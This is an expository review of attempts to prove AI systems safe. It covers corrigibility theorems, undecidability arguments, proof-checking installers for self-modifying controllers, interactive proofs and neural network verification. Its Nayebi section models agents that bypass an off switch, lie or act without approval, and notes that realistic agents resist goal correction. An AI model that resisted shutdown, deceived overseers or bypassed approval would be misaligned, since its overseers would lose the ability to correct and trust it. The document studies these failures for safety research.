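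Flawed knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong beliefs will choose successors that are optimal by those same beliefs, so it passes on its error without enlarging it. The error can still be harmful, as the discounting example shows. If the agent's choices are also even slightly imperfect, the exponential term returns.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly. A more realistic model might make large errors rarer than small ones. They also leave open whether an agent that could reason about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. But a proof in advance has to cover the worst case, and here it would need to bound the error of every successor as well as the first version.

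### A proof that allows for error

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved theorems that explicitly allow for errors in an agent's learning and planning. They concern *corrigibility*, which differs from goal preservation. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues listed five criteria for it. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the off switch, doesn't try to get it pressed, builds only successors that also obey the switch, and otherwise pursues its task, which can be almost anything. It should let people switch it off and correct its goal, whereas the realistic agent would resist the correction.

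Before Nayebi's design, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) described agents that satisfy all five criteria. It also described a case in which an agent provably satisfies them but is still less corrigible than people would like.

Nayebi models one round of supervision as a game. The assistant can act at once and bypass the off switch, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or shut the assistant down. It can also send messages. Its total utility is a weighted sum of five utilities, which engineers would train separately:

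| Utility | What it rewards | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 2.2 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 1.2 |
| Truthfulness | Sending no false messages | −1 or 1 | 1.1 |
| Low impact | Leaving various other goals as achievable as before | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| Task | Doing the job | −B to B | 0.01 |

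The weights are meant to ensure that success at the task can never make up for a breach of safety. Suppose that B = 1 and that any impact at all brings the full penalty of −1. A lie lowers truthfulness from 1 to −1, which takes 2.2 off the total. It can add back at most 1 through low impact and 0.02 through the task, so the total falls by at least 1.18, which is the safety margin for lying. The margin is also 1.18 if the agent acts without approval or turns itself off, and 0.98 if it has an avoidable impact. In a single round without errors, the best policy is therefore always to wait, tell the truth and avoid impact.

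Over T rounds with errors, Nayebi's bound is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \Big(\varepsilon_{ctrl}+\frac{4\,\varepsilon_{model}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\;\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{1}{\gamma^{t}}$$

A failure is any round in which the assistant lies, has an avoidable impact or doesn't wait. The planner's policy falls short of the best by at most ε_ctrl, and the learned total is off by at most ε_model in each round. The Δ_j are the three safety margins, each of which must be larger than ε₀, the most that an agent could gain in later rounds by failing now.

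With γ = 0.05, ε₀ is 0.58, which leaves margins of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Over three rounds, the last two factors multiply to about 2,456, so if ε_ctrl and ε_model are each one in a million, the chance of failure is at most 1.3%. This bound rises to 26% over four rounds, and over five it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. It grows this fast because of the powers of 1/γ, as it did for the almost rational agent. An agent that discounts heavily can fail badly in a later round and still have an almost optimal plan.

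A γ of 0.05 means that the agent values a reward tomorrow at a twentieth of the same reward today, which is too little for an agent that must store water until summer. But γ can't be much larger here. Nayebi gives 1/3 as the limit in the most favourable case, and if the weights also have to keep their strict order, the three conditions can hold together only for γ below 1/11. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards when γ is larger. That seems unlikely to help by itself, because the safety utilities make up nearly all of the total, and shrinking them would shrink the margins too.

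The conditions on the error terms are also hard to meet. Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires an upper bound on the error that holds in every possible history. A learned measure of truthfulness might be excellent on average but completely wrong about one kind of lie. And ε_ctrl compares the agent's policy with the best policy under the true utilities, which the engineers can't observe.

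For agents that create other agents, the theorem assumes much of what Goertzel wanted to prove. Nayebi defines the spawning action so that every new agent inherits the same utilities. Nayebi's 2026 version adds a penalty to the low-impact utility for any change to the agent's values. This gives the agent a reason to keep its values, but the designers still have to make sure that each copy is exact and that its learned utilities stay accurate in whatever situations it meets.

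Corrigibility also doesn't ensure good results. If the overseer approves everything, a perfectly corrigible assistant can do harm in every round. For a single round, Nayebi proves that people benefit on average if the overseer stops every action that is worse than shutting down, shutting down does no harm on average, and the errors are small enough. The condition for several rounds can hold only if the task always brings the maximum reward B and the errors are zero, so it covers almost no cases. The bound on the gradual erosion of human control is almost as weak. Even when no failure occurs, it allows an 87% chance that people lose nine-tenths of their control within three rounds.

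### What a checker could settle

The guarantee lapses if attackers overwrite the five utilities, so Nayebi also asks whether someone could check an arbitrary agent afterwards. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. Anyone could build an agent that runs a given program and misbehaves only if the program stops, so such an algorithm would also decide whether any program stops, which is impossible. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can use current proposals for supervising AI, such as debates between two systems. The result does not rule out a proof about a particular agent that still has its original utilities, and such a proof may well exist.

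The question is decidable over a fixed number of steps, because a computer could in principle simulate every possible run. Nayebi claims that a fast randomised test is enough, and that it need not reveal the agent's code or its users' data. But the test in the proof simulates the agent many times and accepts it if the estimated failure rate is below a quarter. It would usually accept an agent that fails in one run out of ten. The test can distinguish an agent that usually fails from one that never does, but it cannot establish that the chance of failure is zero, as Nayebi's proposition requires. A fast test for a zero chance of failure would also solve the satisfiability problem, because an agent could toss a coin for each variable in a logical formula and fail only if the formula came out true. Its chance of failure would then be zero exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

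## Theorems that say safety cannot be decided in general

Nayebi's result that no algorithm can check every agent is one case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Several recent papers use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can ever certify an AGI as safe. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property correctly for every program. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on how the program answers its inputs, not on the wording of its code, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. For example, if a release above 500 cubic metres a second would flood the valley, "the reservoir program never orders more than 500" is a property of this kind.

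### Rice's proof, applied to goals

The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program A and input x, whether A ever stops when it runs on x. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Now take any non-trivial semantic property, and assume that a program that never answers lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let Q be some program that has it. For any A and x, we can build a program M that handles an input y as follows:

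1. M sets y aside and runs A on x.
2. If that run ends, M runs Q on y and gives Q's answer.

If A stops on x, M behaves exactly like Q and has the property; otherwise, M never produces an output and lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide the property for every program could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies a similar construction to lasting goals. For each program A and input x, it describes a system that pursues its initial goal while simulating A on x in the background, and permanently changes its goal if the simulation ends. The system keeps its initial goal forever if and only if A never halts on x. So no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether it will keep its initial goal forever.

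### All programs and one program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) shows in the same way that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm people. The paper concludes that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine, because such a machine must be able to run any program.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A computer that can run any program might be connected to the reservoir's gates only through a device that reduces any order above 500 to 500. The cap holds whatever the computer calculates, even if *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* is right to argue, from Gödel's and Turing's theorems, that sufficiently powerful AI must behave unpredictably.

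Programmers routinely write simple, provable programs in languages that can express any computation. Alfonseca and colleagues expected no help from methods that verify restricted classes of programs, because a superintelligence would be written in such a language. But the choice of language doesn't rule out verification. Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet people have proved many sorting programs correct. Similarly, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the theorem to show that no algorithm can decide which programs are AGIs, but this doesn't mean that nobody can build one.

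Strictly speaking, a yes-or-no question about a single program is always decidable, because a one-line algorithm that prints the right answer decides it. But we need a proof to know which answer is right.

Rice's theorem does imply, though, that in any sound formal system T, some safe programs have no safety proof. Suppose that T could prove the safety of every program that never orders more than 500. We could then take any program and try it on more and more readings while searching T for a safety proof. Eventually we would find either an order above 500 or a proof, so we could decide safety for every program, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. Goertzel is asking for a design that does have a safety proof.

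### Gumbau Mezquita's argument

The most ambitious impossibility claim comes from Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which argues that a system can be certified to stay safe only if its behavior has stopped changing.

Even for systems that don't modify themselves, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program on an unlimited range of inputs. By Gödel's theorem, a formal system may also be unable to prove that a particular AGI is safe, even if it is.

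Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking only finite cases does not get around the two theorems, even though real computers are finite, and cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. (First-order logic is the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". A structure is a set of objects with relations between them, such as the time steps and memory cells of a computer.) For any program, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run, from the starting contents of memory through each permitted step to the final stop. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the program stops. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if the program never stops, so an algorithm that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would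 solve the halting problem.

A computer can check any single finite machine by exhaustive search, but no algorithm can do the same for all finite machines at once. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because the reservoir has one control computer and perhaps a few successors, and because many statements about all finite machines do have proofs.

Checking even a single machine can be *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. Gumbau Mezquita says that the worst cases need exponential time if some of these problems have no fast solution. That assumption is too weak for his conclusion, since a method's running time could grow faster than every fixed power of the input's size but still slower than exponentially.

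He sums up these results as a trilemma. No verifier can be sound, fast and *complete* at once, where a complete verifier approves every safe system. But an incomplete verifier, even one that refuses most safe systems, is good enough if it approves the one the designer wants to build.

### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita then lets the system modify itself. He represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the code x of each version into the code Φ(x) of its successor. What the successor does may depend only on what the present version does. Write φₓ for the behaviour of program x and S for the set of safe behaviours. His theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to the set

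$$\{x : \varphi_x \in S \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in S\}$$

No algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status stays the same after one modification, assuming that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Keeping the same status is a semantic property. The program that never answers has it and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

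He concludes that even if we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be. His example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, but no successor returns an answer for any input except 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question is whether the present version is safe.

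A better example shows that the claim still holds. Suppose each version of the reservoir program orders a release of 100 and displays some text. Its successor reads the text as a program A with an input x. Given reading number k, the successor runs A on x for k steps, then orders 600 if A has stopped by then and 100 otherwise. Every present version is safe, but its successor is safe only if A never stops on x. So under some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can predict for every safe version whether its successor is safe.

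A system that never stops changing can still have a certificate. Suppose that version n orders 100 and displays the number n, and that its successor displays n + 1. The same rule might turn any version that displays the word "flood" into one that orders 600, so the theorem's conditions can hold. A simple induction still proves that the series starting from 0 stays safe forever.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* draws a more careful conclusion from similar mathematics. No algorithm that always gives an answer can approve every good self-change and no bad ones, but this limit disappears if the number of proposed changes and the time for evaluating them are bounded.

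### A system that accepts only proved changes

A counting program isn't of much use, but the reservoir's engineers could build something better on the same principle. They write a short program, the installer, that decides which controller runs the gates. A change then happens like this:

1. Any program, including an AI far more capable than the engineers, proposes a new controller. It attaches a certificate, which is meant to be a proof in T that the new controller answers every reading within a minute and never orders more than 500.
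2. The installer checks the certificate line by line while the old controller keeps running.
3. If the proof is valid, the installer switches to the new controller. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

If the first controller is safe, T is sound, the installer works correctly and no controller can alter the installer, then every later controller is also safe, however many there are and however capable the program that designed them. The installer only has to check whether a given text is a valid proof, which an algorithm can do, rather than decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because only the engineers need to trust T, but it would matter if the installer had to approve its own replacement. Amin's interpreter already works in a similar way, changing its rules only after Lean has accepted a proof.

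Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, known as *proof-carrying code*. He accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if a system is allowed to make only certain changes, which would leave it less able to improve. But he argues that certificates don't solve the problem, because nothing guarantees in general that the repeated checks are correct. However, the engineers only need a guarantee for their own installer, which is short and doesn't change.

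He also proves that for any verifier that checks only finitely many inputs, some program behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a good argument against relying on tests. He wrongly extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, but a verifier can also read the code. For example, if the last line of a controller caps every order at 500, a short proof shows that no possible reading can lead to a larger order.

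The same mistake weakens his argument against having one AI supervise another. He reasons that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a proof checker can be much simpler than the system that finds the proofs.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives two conditions for a successful gate of this kind. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts a harmful change at step n, and let pₙ be the chance that it accepts a beneficial one. Then

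$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_n p_n = \infty$$

The first condition limits the total risk, and the second ensures that improvements continue. A gate fails the first condition if it goes on accepting one harmful change in a million indefinitely. The installer meets the first condition if its assumptions hold, because every δₙ is then zero. It meets the second if, for example, at least one beneficial proposal in a hundred always comes with a valid proof.

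### What the system gives up

The installer will reject some safe controllers. One example is a controller that, given reading number k, checks whether the k-th possible text is a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and orders 600 if it is and 100 if it isn't. If T is consistent, this controller never orders 600. But T can't prove that, because it would then prove its own consistency, so the installer rejects the controller.

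For this specification, the system loses no safe behaviour by refusing some safe controllers, though it needs a little more computing time. The engineers can put any controller inside a wrapper that orders a release of 100 if the controller gives no answer within a minute, and reduces any order above 500 to 500. The same short proof works for every wrapped controller. If the original controller was already safe, the wrapper never changes its orders. So for every safe controller that the installer refuses, it accepts a wrapped version that gives the same orders.

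The wrapper works because a quick test can check each order separately. Such a test can't determine whether an order will leave the valley dry next week unless it includes a model of the river. It also can't determine whether a controller still has its original goal, since a controller might never exceed 500 and still no longer aim to prevent floods. To certify that a goal survives, the proposer would have to prove something about how the new controller chooses its orders, and the installer might then reject many useful changes. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how many, because that depends on how well the proposer can design controllers that are easy to prove things about.

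Gumbau Mezquita would say that the system is no longer general, because he counts a system as general only if it can modify itself without restriction. But an AGI as defined here only needs to pursue goals competently across most domains. People do this without being able to rewrite their brains at will, so a system that can't make every change to itself may still be generally intelligent.

### Machines that are sure to halt

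*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem but argues that developers should build new systems from a finite set of parts and operations that provably preserve the desired property, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and the method guarantees that each one has the property.

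They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. They assume a *judge function* that takes an input and an output and returns "true" or "false", and it can't evaluate an output that is never produced. If the model always halts, the system can run the judge function on each output and replace any that fails with a harmless default, much as the wrapper does.

A simple neural network always halts, because its signals pass through a fixed number of layers. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might not, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But if someone runs the model in a loop as an agent, the whole system may still run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, or an internal parameter that eventually forces it into a final state. They also suggest a utility function with a penalty that grows over time, which is much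 weaker than a counter because it only gives the agent a reason to stop.

Halting alone does not make safety decidable. The successor that ran A for k steps always halts, yet we still can't decide in general whether it is safe. Melo and colleagues get a decidable problem only because they also fix the length of the input, so a computer could in principle try every case. If the reservoir's sensors deliver 120 bits, there are about 10³⁶ possible readings, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The judge function avoids this search because it checks only the answers the system gives.

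Gumbau Mezquita objects that the proposal makes safety decidable only for one finite machine at a time. A self-modifying AGI needs a guarantee for whatever finite machine it becomes next, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can verify all finite machines. This is a fair objection to exhaustive checking, but it doesn't affect the plan to build systems from proven parts, because if every permitted operation preserves safety, so does any sequence of them.

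A more practical difficulty is that a reservoir needs a controller for a century. If the program halts every night and restarts each morning from its own notes, the runs form a loop, and a changed goal can pass from one day to the next through the notes.

### Strict definitions and worst cases

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI, under unusual definitions of these terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

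The proof uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will always stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe system therefore can't answer yes, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this by the same argument, but the system can never give the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps N, there is a program that doesn't stop within N steps, and the system needs almost N steps to confirm this, while people who trust it have a short proof.

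The people in this story have an advantage because their proof assumes that the system is safe. If the system used the same assumption to answer yes, it would be wrong. We could create the same problem for a person by writing a program that asks Anna whether it will stop and then does the opposite of what she says. Colleagues who assume that Anna never makes a false claim could work out the answer, but Anna couldn't give it. By this standard, Anna isn't generally intelligent either. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict, that the result concerns worst cases, and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Answering "don't know" to such a puzzle also doesn't move a system away from its goal.

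In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that checking a policy for safety is *coNP-complete*. In such problems, a counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast way to prove that none exists. For example, a controller that orders 600 exactly when the bits of its reading satisfy some complicated logical formula can be very hard to prove safe. But if the engineers put the controller in the wrapper, a few lines prove the result safe, whatever the formula. Yao assumes that the system can be almost any function and that the verifier must handle the worst case. A designer can avoid both conditions. Yao also argues that safe policies are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible policies, but this matters less because engineers don't pick policies at random.

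Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. In response, Young looks for physical limits that hold whatever the software does. At the reservoir, such a limit could be an outlet too narrow to carry more than 500 cubic metres a second.

### Bounds that hold for any intelligence

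Some theorems constrain every possible successor without predicting what any of them will do. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, points out that no AGI will square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals and however it rewrites itself. The wrapper gives the same type of guarantee, since its output cannot exceed 500 whatever the controller sends through it.

Kornai hoped to bind AGIs to morality by turning a 1978 argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth into a formal proof. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value their own freedom and well-being, must therefore claim a right to them, and must grant the same right to every other purposive agent or contradict themselves. Kornai wanted an error rate below one in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, which he thought no physical safeguard could achieve. Mathematics isn't that reliable either, since he estimated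 at least one error per million papers, so he preferred short proofs that many people can check.

Even a perfect proof of Gewirth's conclusion would show at most that ignoring other people's rights is inconsistent. Inconsistent agents exist, so the proof would not make such behaviour impossible in the way that squaring the circle is impossible. Kornai notes that people often live with contradictions, and he worries that an AGI might not recognise humans as purposive agents. He also suggests that AGIs that accept the argument might be fitter than those that don't, and so keep the others in check, but he calls this speculative.

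### Checking a stronger prover

*Interactive proofs* let a weak verifier question a stronger prover that it doesn't trust. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) gives the example of a colour-blind verifier with two wallets. The prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the wallets behind her back, swaps them or not at random, and asks which is which. If the wallets were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and the chance of doing so 100 times in a row is about one in 10³⁰.

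A less obvious protocol could help the reservoir's engineers. Suppose a logical formula over the 120 bits of a sensor reading is true when a controller orders more than 500, and the prover claims that no reading satisfies it. The verifier can test this claim in 120 rounds instead of trying 10³⁶ readings. Each round replaces the problem with a randomly chosen simpler one. A prover whose first claim was false almost certainly has to keep making false claims until the problem is simple enough for the verifier to solve. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has a protocol of this kind, so PSPACE-hardness is a barrier only to a verifier that works alone. The prover still has to solve the hard problem, and in the worst case no real machine may be able to.

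*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* proposes that people use interactive proofs to check the first AGI, and that each generation then checks the next. If the chance of error were one in 10³⁰ per generation, the total risk over a billion generations would be about one in 10²¹. The paper acknowledges that these methods are not sufficient for safety, and that nobody can yet describe ethical rules precisely enough to test whether an AGI follows them.

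Some of its proposed tests are also much weaker than the wallet test. One consists of asking the prover about randomly chosen behaviours. Each round of the wallet test has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, but if only one behaviour in a trillion is unsafe, a million random questions will almost certainly miss it. Another test assigns a prime number to each basic rule and represents a behaviour by the product of its primes, which doesn't record their order. If "sound the alarm" is 2 and "open the gates" is 3, the number is 6 whether the people by the river are warned before the water is released or afterwards.

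## Trained neural networks: what can be proved about them and at what cost

In the designs so far, the goal is a known part of the system. A proof about a Gödel machine can refer to the utility function u, and a proof about GOLEM can refer to the goal evaluator. Today's most capable AI systems have no such part. They are neural networks, formulas that turn one list of numbers into another and contain billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A training program sets the parameters by running the network on examples, measuring how bad its answers are, shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the answers, and repeating this many times. Developers specify what counts as a good answer in the training program, but the finished network doesn't contain that specification.

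Suppose the reservoir's engineers train a network to imitate human operators, using twenty years of records in which high water always followed heavy rain. The network may have learned to respond to the water, the rain or some mixture of the two, and no file contains a weight of 0.7 that would show which. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of studies of such networks, by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

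People can read a trained network's parameters, so they can prove things about what it computes even if they don't understand why it computes that.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most units in the networks below are *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives 0. Here is a network with two of them, which turns the water level x, from 0 to 10 metres, into a release y in cubic metres a second:

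$$y = 100\max(0,\,x-2)\;-\;100\max(0,\,x-6)$$

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 500.

The crudest method is to find the range of each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 8, and the second between 0 and 4. Taking the highest value of the first and the lowest of the second gives y ≤ 800, which is true but too loose to be useful. The first unit reaches 8 only at a level of ten metres, where the second is 4, not 0.

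A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on x. Between 0 and 10 metres, the first unit never rises above the line 0.8x, and the second never falls below the line 0.8(x − 6). Therefore

$$y \;\le\; 80x - 80(x-6) = 480$$

and the proof is complete. The slope of the second line was a free choice. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but a slope of 0 gives only 800 and a slope of 1 gives 600, so a verifier searches for the slope with the best result.

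If the limit were 450, no choice of slope would be enough, and the verifier would have to split the problem into cases. At levels up to six metres, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 4, so y is at most 400. Above six metres, both units are active and y is 100(x − 2) − 100(x − 6), which equals 400. The highest possible release is therefore exactly 400.

A unit is *undecided* if its input can be either positive or negative within the set of inputs that the property covers. For levels between seven and ten metres, neither unit is undecided and the network's output is a single straight line. With n undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Many of them never occur (in the example, the second unit can be active only when the first is), and a good bound can settle a whole group of cases at once, but neither is guaranteed to eliminate enough of them.

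### Why the worst case is hard

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. This means the problem is NP-hard, but a violation is quick to check once found.

This is because a network can encode a logical formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or not b or c" can be represented by the unit max(0, b − a − c), which is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The sum of such units, one per condition, is 0 only if every condition holds. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but two more units per variable can detect this, because max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 at both ends and positive in between. If these differences are added up over all variables, both sums can be 0 at once exactly when the formula has a solution.

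Katz and colleagues also built a verifier, Reluplex, that splits a ReLU into two cases only if it has to. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, solves the remaining linear constraints, and then repairs the mismatches one by one. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so in principle there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods, but some of the proofs took days and others never finished.

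### What verifiers managed in 2026

Nine years later, verifiers handle the same networks in minutes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools in July 2026. Each tool ran on one rented cloud machine and had to prove a given property of a network, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each.

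The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois. It works much like the calculation above, using a graphics processor to optimise the slopes (the α in its name) and splitting cases only where the bounds are too loose. These are some of its results in the main track:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Small changes of wording don't change the class | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
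| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice suits the other aircraft's position | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel by one brightness level doesn't change the class | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the class | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values don't change the class | 20 min on average, at most | 18 of 18 |

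Overall, the tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. That figure slightly overstates its performance, because nearly a third of the problems come from the smallest network in the table, and without them it drops to 91%. The tool settled 1,182 of the problems by finding a counterexample, which means that the network failed.

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network but failed on more than a third of the problems for a *transformer* about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, such as multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for caution because the people who set the problems had removed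 nearly all those with a known counterexample, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would probably not have been penalized.

NP-hardness did not prevent tools from solving problems of the sizes used in the contest either. One set of problems consists of 100 networks that encode random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Trying every assignment would take up to 10³⁰ steps, but four tools solved all of them correctly within the time limits.

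Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight. The competition included image classifiers of this kind. Before the contest, researchers gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of these networks, and it finished all but 5% of them. But these networks are not very accurate. On one standard set of small images, two such classifiers got 58% and 57% right. The second was provably right on only 35% when every pixel could change by up to eight brightness levels.

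### How far a verifier's answer can be trusted

Most of these tools don't yet supply certificates for their proofs, though the organisers aim to require them in the longer term. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 problems. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI wrote most of the code.

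Many verifiers also prove properties for exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds every number. If a network's output is very close to the limit, whether it violates the property can depend on which software runs the network and the order in which it adds the numbers. The organisers chose one version of the software as the reference, which makes the contest fair, but an engineer would need a proof that covers the rounding on the machine at the reservoir.

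### The distance to a frontier model

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their current models, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had about a trillion in 2025. Kimi K2 is about 7,000 times the size of the largest network in the competition and about 13 million times the size of the larger transformer.

The sets of inputs differ even more. Each proof about an image covers only tiny changes to that one image. A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 distinguishes 50,257 of them, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens. An AI agent may read many thousands of tokens and then act on its own output.

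The sentence classifier in the table shows how researchers currently get around this. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proof covers only the small network. It is meant to show that every point in a box around the known rewordings gets the same answer, and it relies on the language model to put other rewordings inside that box. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, some points got a different answer, although those points may not correspond to any real sentence.

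*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and bounds the next token that the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 will produce. The bounds hold within a very small neighbourhood of the numbers that represent a prompt. But the method estimates part of the error and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some of the guarantees were false. With a factor of 2, random sampling and deliberate attacks found no false guarantee in 450 trials, though the share of cases the method could certify fell from 54% to 40% at the main setting. Because the factor comes from experiments, the result is a well-tested estimate and not a proof.

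### Shorter proofs from understanding

Case splitting treats a network's units as unrelated. Someone who knows how the network reaches its answers might find a much shorter proof, just as someone who understands a sorting program doesn't need to test it on every list. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network uses.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried this on very small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible lists, and the simplest proof runs the network on all of them. If the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and check separately that the copying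 works. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which used different amounts of understanding of how the networks work, and applied them to networks from 151 training runs.

There is preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter, and that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a verifier takes the network's parameters and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The proof is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only weakens the bound. This is useful because people or AI systems could propose explanations without anyone having to trust them.

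The bound is only a lower limit on average accuracy, so a network that is provably right on 99% of lists may still be wrong on the ones that matter.

The approach also ran into a problem that probably gets worse as networks grow. No explanation matches a network perfectly, and the remaining errors look like random noise. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. In a network with many layers, each layer can amplify the error allowed for in the previous one. Gross and colleagues call these *compounding structureless errors* and consider them a key obstacle. They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, which would give up the guarantee.

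*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why networks contain so much of this noise. A network stores more concepts than it has units, so most units take part in several concepts. Even after researchers separate the concepts, some connections between them are useless or harmful side effects of this sharing. In the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between concepts went unused over millions of tokens of text. An explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour can leave such connections out, but a proof has to account for them because some unusual input might activate them.

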